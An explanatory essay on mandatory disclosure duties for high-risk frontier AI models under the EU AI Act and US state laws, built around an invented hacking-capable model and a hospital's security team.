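# Mandatory Disclosure of High-Risk AI Models: How Labelling, Notification and Registration Help Others Recognise Dangerous Systems

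## What these disclosure duties are and whom they are meant to help

Mandatory disclosure laws for dangerous AI models require the companies that build the most capable systems to tell an authority, and sometimes the public, that a model exists, what it can do and what has gone wrong with it. The case for these laws starts from the fact that developers know far more about their models than outsiders do. A developer trains a model, tests it and often uses it in-house before anyone else has access. The people it could harm usually learn what it can do when it is launched, or after it has caused harm. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023) write in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that only the companies know what they are building and which safety tests they run, and that even they can only guess at what their competitors have.

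Developers don't know everything their models can do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody can test a general-purpose model exhaustively, because it might excel at too wide a range of tasks. Users keep finding new abilities after release, sometimes simply by asking the model to reason step by step. A disclosure can therefore pass on at most what the developer has found, though that is still a good deal more than a hospital or a ministry could find out alone.

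### Four kinds of duty, seen from a hospital

An invented example helps to distinguish the duties. In this example, a company trains a model called Corvid, which can read a piece of software, find a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and write a program that uses the flaw to break in, all without a skilled operator. Such a model is plausible, since in June 2026 The Record described Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as able to discover and target these unknown flaws (called zero-days) autonomously. The example also involves a hospital whose small security team looks after patient records, scanners and a remote-login server that it should have replaced two years ago.

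*Labelling* means attaching to the model a short standard statement of what harm it could enable and how severe that harm could be. Corvid's capability label might read: "offensive cyber, severe; finds and exploits unknown flaws without expert help". From those few words the hospital's team would learn what to prepare for. It would replace the login server now, and it would stop counting on a comfortable delay between the discovery of a flaw and the first attack on it. It would not learn who can use Corvid. (Legislators also use "labelling" for the marking of AI-made images and text, which is a separate matter.)

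*Notification* is a message telling an authority that a model has met a condition in the law, often a threshold of computing power used in training. Corvid's developer would tell the regulator that it has trained a model above that threshold. The hospital would hear of this only if the regulator passed the message on, and even then it would learn only that someone had trained a large model.

*Registration* is an entry in a list that an authority keeps and may or may not make public. According to LexBlog, New York's RAISE Act, for example, bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model (broadly, one of the largest general-purpose models) in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement. Only a public entry for Corvid would directly help the hospital's team, by giving it a company name and perhaps a contact. The team could then ask its software suppliers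 whether any of their products run on Corvid.

*Incident reporting* comes after something has gone wrong, so it would reach the hospital last of the four duties, but with the most urgent information. The US state laws define a class of critical safety incidents, and the one that matters most to the hospital is theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Thieves who copy Corvid's weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot refuse their requests or close their accounts. A security team that heard of the theft the same day could put extra people on watch and take the old server offline.

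One law may impose several of these duties at once. In New York, a developer may have to publish a model report (the document on abilities, tests and safeguards that accompanies a model), report incidents and register. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies to track these duties separately because they arise from different provisions.

### Five steps from rule to response

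Part of the purpose of disclosure is to let people outside the developer recognise a dangerous model and know what is dangerous about it. This is its *identifying function*, and it is what the hospital wants. The hospital is one of many *third parties*, meaning anyone other than the developer who may need to respond to such a model. A regulator wants a company's name and address. A cloud host wants to know which of the models on its machines is the dangerous one, while an insurer wants to know how much worse next year's break-ins may be. Researchers and other states have other questions. For any of them to recognise a particular system and respond to it, five things have to happen.

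1. **A rule catches the model.** If the law counts only computing power and Corvid is a small model with a narrow talent for hacking, its developer owes no report.
2. **The developer describes the model.** The description has to convey the danger. "Strong performance on coding tasks" is true of Corvid and useless to the hospital.
3. **The record reaches those who need it.** A frank account of Corvid's abilities in a sealed government file does not help a security team three hundred miles away.
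4. **An outsider matches the record to a running system.** The hospital sees odd traffic at its login server. Nothing in the traffic bears Corvid's name.
5. **The outsider can act.** The team may know exactly what it faces and still have no patch for a scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business.

The chain works only if all five steps succeed. If each step worked four times in five, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about one time in three (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). Those figures are only an illustration, and real failures would cluster. A developer that hides a model from the regulator at the first step, for example, is unlikely to write a candid description at the second. A hospital in the middle of an attack needs the fourth step, but one that is only preparing for future attacks can do without it, because the news that models like Corvid exist is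 reason enough to replace an old server.

### Other purposes, and another meaning of "high-risk"

Besides identifying dangerous systems, lawmakers want disclosure to provide accountability, which means having somebody to fine or sue. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) bases this on company registration, which requires a company to name an agent who accepts legal papers on its behalf, the first step in a lawsuit. Lawmakers also hope for deterrence, since a developer that must file its test results has a motive to run the tests properly. Finally, they hope officials will learn from the filings and have facts to use when they write the next rule.

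A confidential file can serve every one of those purposes, but it does almost nothing for the hospital unless an official reads it and warns the staff. An anonymous warning that criminals are sharing a stolen copy of Corvid would help the hospital a great deal, even though it would give a court nobody to punish. A disclosure law can therefore succeed by its sponsors' measures and still leave outsiders unable to recognise a dangerous model.

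The term "high-risk AI" can also confuse readers, because the EU's AI Act defines a *high-risk AI system* as one put to a listed sensitive use. McKernon and colleagues named critical infrastructure, education, law enforcement and migration among those uses, and hiring is another. The software the hospital uses to rank job applicants can therefore fall into this class, even though it can't break into computer systems. Corvid may not, because it is sold as a general assistant for programmers. The Act has a separate class for the most capable general-purpose models, called GPAI models with systemic risk, and Corvid would belong there if it belonged in either class. McKernon and colleagues also judged that the Act's registration of high-risk systems works mainly as a directory of contacts, so it would do little to help others recognise a dangerous model even if the model were in the high-risk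 class.

Anderljung and colleagues had explained a year earlier why rules based on how a model is used miss models of this kind. Nobody can list all the users of a general-purpose model in advance, and its most dangerous abilities may be discovered only after those users have it. Regulating a few safety-critical sectors leaves out the criminals and hostile states that would use Corvid most. They therefore focused on the model itself, wherever it ends up.

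### Where the idea came from

*Frontier AI Regulation* is the usual starting point for the present laws. The paper, whose 24 authors include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The word "could" is deliberate, because much of what the paper proposes has to happen before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. It identifies three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably stop misuse of a released model, and models spread fast through open release, imitation or theft. To address these, it proposes three building blocks: processes for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements that show regulators what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply with the standards.

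Today's disclosure duties grew out of the second block, which was meant to inform regulators. The argument was that a regulator without information targets the wrong things or writes rules that backfire. The proposal lists four ways to supply that information: voluntary disclosure, mandatory reporting, audits, and protection for whistleblowers. It also recommends storing as little as possible and letting only a few officials see it, because a detailed account of a dangerous model is itself worth stealing. This precaution is reasonable, but it makes the third of the five steps harder, since every safeguard that keeps a record from thieves tends to keep it from the hospital as well.

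Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly made the reporting idea a concrete proposal in July 2023. Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, is an author of all three of these early texts. Developers would confidentially tell a national registry the size, training methods, training data and known capabilities of each model above a threshold of size and capability, but would not hand over its weights. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would have reason to ask for proof of registration. The stated aims were to show governments who was building such models, help them enforce export controls and biological weapons laws, build expertise in the civil service, and separate companies willing to comply from those that merit closer scrutiny.

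Under this scheme, the hospital could find out that a supplier's model is registered, but not that it is as good as Corvid at breaking into servers. The hospital might well mistake registration for a mark of safety. The authors deliberately rejected a public list. The draft AI Act of the time would have put details of such models in a public database, but they thought some commercial details deserved protection.

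The federal government soon acted on the reporting idea. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models", which are, roughly, very large models with possible military or criminal uses. Companies had to report planned and current training, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Until official testing guidance existed, those results had to cover any tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself. Corvid's developer would have had to report the findings that concern the hospital, but only to the federal government, because the reporting clause did not provide for warning anyone else.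 Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them, which gave officials a second way to notice who might be training a model.

In September 2024, McKernon and colleagues observed that no existing model yet met the order's computing threshold. They proposed a registry that would let governments monitor the most advanced models, help them find the models to which a rule applies, support new regulation, and build expertise in the public sector. Developers would register each model before public release and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. A model that its developer uses only internally would not appear in the registry, although Anderljung and colleagues had already warned that thieves can take a model before release.

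The most useful part of the 2024 proposal for recognising dangerous systems is its comparison with other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a database of unique identifiers for medical devices, with product names, models and versions, to track each device through its life. A nurse who suspects that an infusion pump is faulty can read the identifier off the casing. McKernon and colleagues suggested linking a model registry to a database of incidents, so that officials could trace an incident to a registered model. But a hospital attacked by a model over the internet has no physical device to check for an identifier, so officials could use the link only after somebody had worked out which model it was.

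President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025 (The White House, 2025), and its federal replacement is voluntary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order also sets out plans for a clearinghouse for information on AI-related software flaws and threats. The clearinghouse comes closer than anything in the 2023 order to a channel that could reach a hospital, but the Service's analysts warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still before Congress in November 2026, when one of its sponsors proposed letting stronger state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA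 Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Binding duties exist elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, and California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, and New York has already opened the portal through which large developers must register.

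## Which models the rules catch

Corvid's developer has duties to a regulator only once some fact about the model or the company, called the *trigger*, brings it under the law. Legislators can choose from four triggers: the computing power used in training, the size of the company, the measured ability of the model, and an authority's decision to single the model out. Most laws combine two or more because each trigger fails in different cases.

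### The case for each trigger

Training compute is the first of the four to be known. A developer reserves chips and money for a large training run well before it starts, so it can work out roughly how many operations the run will take before there is a model to test. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should therefore estimate the total before the main run and notify the Commission if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the AI Act on them. The Commission also wanted a figure that is simple to work out, and compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in a single number. It concedes that this number is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

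A company's revenue is already in its accounts, where an auditor can check it. A revenue floor spares start-ups that have no compliance department. It also saves officials' time, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue of company-based triggers in general in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They count only five to ten American firms that build frontier systems, and say the few people in government who understand the technology should watch those firms.

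Measured capability comes closest to what the hospital fears. A test of whether a model can break into servers would catch Corvid even if Corvid were a tenth of its size, but not an enormous model that is good only at poetry. Capability is also the underlying test in the EU Act. A general-purpose model counts as one with systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that it has them. The Commission expects the bar to rise as models improve, so a model released in three years with Corvid's abilities could fall below it and still be just as dangerous to the hospital's old login server.

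Designation deals with the cases that no formula foresaw. The Commission may classify a model as one with systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model
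- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results in tests of ability, including how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- its number of registered end-users

Of these, only the test results would show whether a model is good at hacking. The rest describe its size, what it handles and how popular it is.

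### Where the lines are

The three American state laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that gave the RAISE Act its final form, matches California's figures, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses them too. An earlier version of the New York law set the threshold for companies at 100 million dollars of compute spending, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves its threshold to an implementing decree.

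| Law | Class | Line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model (the Commission's guide figure) | More than 10^23 operations, and able to generate language, or images or video from text |
| EU AI Act | GPAI model with systemic risk (presumed) | More than 10^25 operations |
| California, New York, Illinois | Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations |
| California, New York, Illinois | Large frontier developer | Developer of a frontier model with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, including affiliates |
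| South Korea AI Basic Act | System with added safety duties | At least 10^26 operations |

The three states apply their revenue test only to companies that have trained a frontier model. The test determines how much a company has to disclose.

The European threshold is under pressure because many models exceed it. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI, which estimates training compute from public information, had identified more than 30 such models. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to exceed it within months. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the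 AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which draws on an internal Commission note, lists that review as a priority for the year and the criteria for systemic risk as work to set aside. This order helps companies that want relief from the numerical threshold more than it helps anyone who hopes the classification will reflect danger more accurately.

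### Working out the number

For most large language models, a developer can estimate training compute by multiplying three things:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of *tokens*, the word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 is there because running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards to correct the parameters takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, P is the number of active parameters.

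Suppose that Corvid has 200 billion active parameters and that its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Then

C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25.

Corvid's training compute is above the EU threshold and less than a fifth of the American one, so its developer would have to notify the European Commission but not the state of New York. Some real models also fall between the two thresholds. According to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, Austria's regulator put the training compute of Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

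A developer can also calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. One of the Commission's worked examples uses Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed. At that rate Corvid would need about 10 million chip-hours, or six weeks on 10,000 chips. A cloud company would notice a customer of that size, so compute is one of the few triggers that someone other than the developer can partly check.

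The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent. Corvid stays above the threshold even if the true figure is 30 percent lower. But a developer that honestly estimates 0.8 × 10^25 may have trained a model at 1.04 × 10^25 without notifying anyone.

### Later training and other people's models

After training a model on text, developers now also *fine-tune* it on selected examples and apply *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry observers who estimated that this later training used 10 to 20 percent of the compute budget in 2025. The standard view had once been about 1 percent, and many of those observers expected the share to grow.

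New York's text counts the compute used in the original run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. To become a frontier model there, Corvid would still need later training that used about four and a half times as much compute as its original run. The definition leaves some practical questions open, such as whether to count the compute used to generate artificial training data.

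Ball and Ramakrishnan raised that question in early July 2025, and eleven days later the Commission answered it for Europe in its guidelines. As a general rule, developers count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. By the same reasoning, failed attempts in reinforcement learning should count too. Developers may leave out compute used for safety testing, for experiments whose results they discard, and for generating artificial data that is publicly available. The states may answer differently, so two regulators could disagree about whether the same model exceeds the same threshold.

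The rules are harder to apply to a company that modifies a model somebody else has trained. New York defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. This most naturally means that a start-up that slightly adjusts a finished frontier model does not become a frontier developer, since it never used that much computing power itself.

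Under the Commission's rule, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Corvid, that limit is 6 × 10^24 operations. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. If the original model has systemic risk and the modification exceeds the limit, the modified model is also classed as having systemic risk, and the company must notify the Commission.

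Few modifications use close to a third of the original model's compute, as the Commission acknowledges. A group that wanted to improve Corvid's hacking, or train it to stop refusing criminal requests, might need one percent or less. The one-third figure is only an indication, and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An official could therefore treat a dangerous modification as a new model even if it used little compute. But the official would first have to learn of it, and a group below the limit has little reason to think it must notify anyone.

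### Why compute is becoming a weaker sign of danger

Training methods improve, so the same ability takes less compute each year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance at predicting text had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If hacking ability follows the same trend, which the estimate does not establish, a developer could match Corvid with less than 10^25 operations about seven months after its release. An ability that first took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 a little over two years later at the central estimate, but the plausible range runs from under a year and a half to almost four years. Because the range is so wide, a legislator who wanted to lower the threshold in step with progress would not know how fast to lower it.

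*Distillation* is even quicker. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the small model gains much of the stronger one's skill. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the stronger model does not count towards the small one's total. Suppose a rival uses Corvid to generate a trillion tokens of worked examples of break-ins, then trains a 20-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the text takes about 4 × 10^23 operations, and training on it takes about 1.2 × 10^23. Even if the rival counts both, the total is around 5 percent of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

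The training-compute figure doesn't include computation at run time. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem before it answers, and on many tasks it does better the longer it works. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a far smaller version that could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly would not have reached the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, California's failed 2024 bill. They also ask whether a hundred small models working in parallel are less dangerous than a single large one. An attacker trying to break into the hospital's systems decides how long a model works on the task, long after the developer has filed its estimate.

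Even the largest developers do not always use more training compute for newer models. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI probably used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, because it had focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. A regulator who ranked the two by training compute would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

The compute line is still useful. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with its next generation, and Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves think the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any line set today. The line is fairly good at catching the first model to reach a dangerous ability, since that usually takes a large run by a rich company, but it is poor at catching the cheaper models that reach the same ability a year or two later. The hospital can get early warning from the first model,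 but may well be attacked by one of the later ones.

### Regulating companies instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the rules should be triggered by a characteristic of the company. Their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. They argue that companies change more slowly than models, and that legislators without a technical background can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

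One argument for regulating AI developers, and not only their models, is an analogy with banking. American law supervises banks as companies because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drugs rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so the law regulates them one at a time. Some dangers of AI also come from the company. A developer may guard a valuable training method badly, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, and rules about particular models would not address either problem.

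Outsiders trying to recognise a dangerous system encounter models rather than companies. Knowing that Corvid's developer spends a billion dollars a year does little to help the hospital's team. The team needs to know which of that developer's models can find unknown flaws. If thieves are running a stolen copy of a model, the developer's procedures no longer have any effect on that copy.

This objection applies more to what companies file than to which companies must file. A law could use spending to decide which companies are covered, then require a separate record for each of their capable models, whatever its size. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for requirements about particular models within a broader regime. Such a law would have covered o1-mini, which a compute threshold of 10^26 almost certainly would not have. It seems to me the better design for helping others identify large developers'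 dangerous models, though it would not cover a small company that has distilled Corvid.

### Dangerous models missed and harmless ones caught

Besides small models, rules with a compute trigger can miss very large models that are too specialised. The American definitions of a frontier model require broad training data and general-purpose output. A model trained only on the genetic sequences of viruses could therefore use 10^27 operations and fall outside the definitions, even if it was very useful to someone building a biological weapon. The EU's class has a similar condition, which sensibly excludes chess programs and weather models. The harmless models that a compute trigger catches are mostly inefficiently trained ones, such as a general chatbot that took 1.1 × 10^25 operations to reach the standard of several years ago. In the EU, the developer of such a chatbot can ask the Commission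 for an exception.

A revenue threshold misses a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell yet. In New York, such a laboratory would still be a frontier developer if it trained a large enough model, but it would not have to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, which are the part the hospital could use. New York also exempts accredited universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research. A law that relied on company size alone would also be too broad, because it would require filings on every toy model a large company released.

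A rule triggered by a model's capabilities misses any dangerous capability that nobody has tested for. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would also give developers a reason not to test, since a developer that never tests Corvid against a live server never learns that it has to report the model. If the capability test is too general, the rule also catches harmless models. A model that leads the world in mathematics and translation may match "the most advanced models" in the EU's sense and still be no use for breaking into a server.

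The Commission can designate a model largely because it is popular, since many of the Annex XIII criteria concern size and reach. It cannot designate a model it has never heard of, and a model that a criminal group distils from Corvid for its own use will have no registered business users to count towards its reach.

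## What must be filed, with whom and when

A developer covered by one of these laws must send an authority specific information by a set date. The information may be a calculation, a list of shareholders or an account of a theft. Most of it goes only to officials, so it matters to the hospital which parts become public and how long that takes.

### Europe: notification within two weeks

Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the legal condition for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that it will. The Commission's *Article 52* gives this deadline, reproducing the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026.

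If Corvid's developer works out on the first day of the six-week training run that the model will exceed the threshold, the notification is due four weeks before training ends. It must include evidence that the model meets the condition, and for a model above the compute threshold, an estimate of compute should be enough. Nobody can test the finished model against a server until training ends. The Commission therefore learns very early that a big model is coming, but the notification contains almost none of the information that would interest a hospital.

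A developer that wants an exception attaches its arguments to the notification. The Commission may designate a model that its developer has not reported if it learns of the model some other way.

Once a model is in the class, its developer has further duties. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists "cyber offence" among the large-scale harms that developers of the most advanced models must address, so Corvid's developer should at some point have to consider the danger that worries the hospital. The Act also requires these developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules. They must do so "without undue delay", a phrase that does not specify a number of hours.

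Every developer of a general-purpose model, whether or not the model is dangerous, must also document certain facts about it and give them to the authorities or to downstream providers, the firms that build products on the model. If the hospital's scheduling software runs on Corvid, its supplier is a downstream provider and can expect documentation. The hospital, as the supplier's customer, would have to ask for it. The Commission has also opened a channel for downstream providers to report suspected violations by a model's developer, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A hospital that is targeted by Corvid but has no other contact with it gets neither the documentation nor access to the channel.

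### The European list of models

The last paragraph of Article 52 is the most promising provision for outsiders. It requires the Commission to ensure that a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, while respecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. This is the only public list in these laws whose entries must be models that somebody has classified as unusually capable.

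It is uncertain whether the list exists. The European Commission's page for Article 52 links to its guidelines on the scope of the duties but not to a list. This is weak evidence that there is no list, since the Commission could have published one elsewhere. Enforcement does not give outsiders a substitute for the list. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information about model safety and security on 29 August 2026, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission has not publicly identified the companies that received them.

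Suppose the Commission publishes the list tomorrow and Corvid is on it. The hospital's team would learn the model's name and legal class. It would also find dozens of other names, including general chatbots with no special hacking ability, because so many models now exceed the threshold. Article 52 doesn't require the list to include the reason for any entry, so a team with one afternoon to prepare couldn't tell from the list which models to read about.

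### Europe's other register

The Act sets up a separate EU database for AI systems classed as high-risk because of how they are used. A provider registers itself and its system there and states the system's intended purpose. A hospital may one day be able to look up the program that ranks its job applicants.

A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Help Net Security gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI built into regulated products. Until the rules apply, there is little to register in the database.

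The delay costs the hospital something as an employer and as a buyer of medical equipment, but very little in its defence against Corvid.

### New York: a register of companies

New York registers companies through the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new body inside the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect, to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

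The statute spells out what they file. Under section 1428 of the General Business Law, whose text is in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a disclosure statement identifies:

- the developer, and every name under which it does business
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office it has in New York
- its larger owners
- a first, second and third contact person, with their details

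A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent trades on a stock exchange, the threshold is 50 percent, so a company with many small shareholders may have nobody to list. A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the frontier model gets a new owner. It must also pay a share of DIGIT's costs. After a hearing, the office may impose a penalty of 1,000 dollars a day for a missing or false statement.

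These four items would help a prosecutor, who wants to know whom to serve with papers and who is behind the company, but none of them concerns a model. So a developer with one harmless frontier model and a developer with five dangerous ones could file statements that differ only in names and addresses.

The public sees even less, because DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that have filed but leave out their contact details. Those contacts are for inquiries from DIGIT and other government bodies, so a hospital looking for someone to call would find only a company name. The list also omits some companies that build frontier models. A laboratory with annual revenue of $400 million, for example, would have to file incident reports and a basic model report but would not have to register, so DIGIT could receive a report of a serious incident from a developer that is not on its list.

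Section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", in the form that the office prescribes. On a natural reading, DIGIT could ask each developer to name its frontier models and attach a short capability label to each, without new legislation. The section does not require DIGIT to publish the answers, but it forbids publication only of the contact details. A developer might well object that such a demand goes beyond a section about corporate identity.

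DIGIT is also new, and made its first full-time hire in September 2026, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers. A separate unit in the Attorney General's office will pursue violations of the Act. It was still hiring when it was announced on 17 November.

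### New York: models, internal use and incidents

Registration is the least informative of New York's duties. The others concern what a developer's models do, and a dated example shows their sequence. Corvid falls below the American compute threshold, so suppose that its developer trains a successor, Corvid 2, with 2 × 10^26 operations and now has more than 500 million dollars in revenue.

Engineers at the company start using Corvid 2 on 3 May 2027. The public isn't told, because New York requires a model report only when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. But a large developer must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal* use. The statute requires these summaries quarterly unless DIGIT agrees to another reasonable schedule, and the National Law Review reports that the Department of Financial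 Services currently wants each one within 30 days after the quarter ends. If the company assesses Corvid 2 in its first week of use, DIGIT may not receive the summary until 30 July, nearly three months later.

The summary then stays with DIGIT. Section 1422, set out in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), requires the office to limit access to authorised staff and exempts the assessments from the state's public-records law. This secrecy keeps the details from thieves, but it also means that no hospital can request the only official pre-release record of the model's danger.

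The company releases Corvid 2 on 1 September and publishes a model report no later than that day. Section 1421, set out in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires all frontier developers to give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. The hospital would get a name, a date and an address for questions, which is more than the register offers, but it would not learn from these details that Corvid 2 can break into a server.

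Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, describe how far outside evaluators took part, and list the other steps they took under their safety framework. These disclosures could warn the hospital. If Corvid 2's developer treats cyber attack as a catastrophic risk and found a severe ability when testing for it, the summary should include that finding. The developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

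The developer publishes the report on its own website. Section 1421 doesn't require it to file a copy with DIGIT, and a system card counts as the report if it covers the required points. Anyone who wants to compare the hacking ability of ten companies' models must therefore read documents on ten websites, some of them hundreds of pages long. Large developers must also publish their safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The framework describes the thresholds a company uses to decide that a capability is dangerous. Readers can consult it before a model exists, but it covers only what would concern the company, not what the company has built.

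Incident reports have the shortest deadline, at 72 hours. If the developer determines at noon on Friday 1 October 2027 that a critical safety incident has occurred, its report must reach DIGIT by noon on Monday. The 72 hours can also start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that such an incident has happened, so it cannot extend the deadline by investigating slowly. It can correct or add to the report later.

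If the company discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. It must still file the 72-hour report, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), which cites DIGIT's page. The 24-hour notice is probably the best provision in the Act for the hospital, because public safety agencies routinely warn people, which financial regulators mostly do not do.

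Section 1422 requires the reporting form to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It lists no separate field for the model's name or capabilities. A sensible company would include both in the statement, and a sensible official would ask for them if they were missing. But a report containing only "unauthorised transfer of model weights on 29 September, not associated with internal use" and a line on why the incident qualified might satisfy the list and leave DIGIT unable to tell anyone which model was stolen or what it can do.

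DIGIT may pass an incident report to other governmental entities at its discretion, after considering factors such as the incident's severity and any continuing risk. A city-run hospital might count as a governmental entity, but a private one would not, and section 1422 sets up no procedure for warning it. Incident reports are also exempt from the public-records law. Outsiders can count on a yearly report, starting in January 2028, which DIGIT sends to the governor and legislative leaders with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. In the example, the hospital might learn from the 2028 report that an unnamed model had an unspecified incident the previous autumn.

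Members of the public may also report a suspected critical safety incident to DIGIT, so the hospital could describe the odd traffic at its login server and say that it suspects an AI system. The statute requires DIGIT to review reports from developers ("shall") but only permits it to review those from the public ("may"). DIGIT has only a handful of staff and will probably read the developers' reports first, even though a victim may notice a stolen model before its owner does.

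### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires the same safety frameworks and model reports as New York's RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so one report on Corvid 2 would satisfy both laws. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and its model reports are posted on public websites, so the hospital can already read them wherever in the country it is.

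The states differ more on incident reporting. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, California gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if death is imminent, while New York gives 72 hours. In the example, the California report on Corvid 2 could arrive as late as 16 October, twelve days after New York's deadline, which is enough time for someone with a stolen hacking model to attack many servers.

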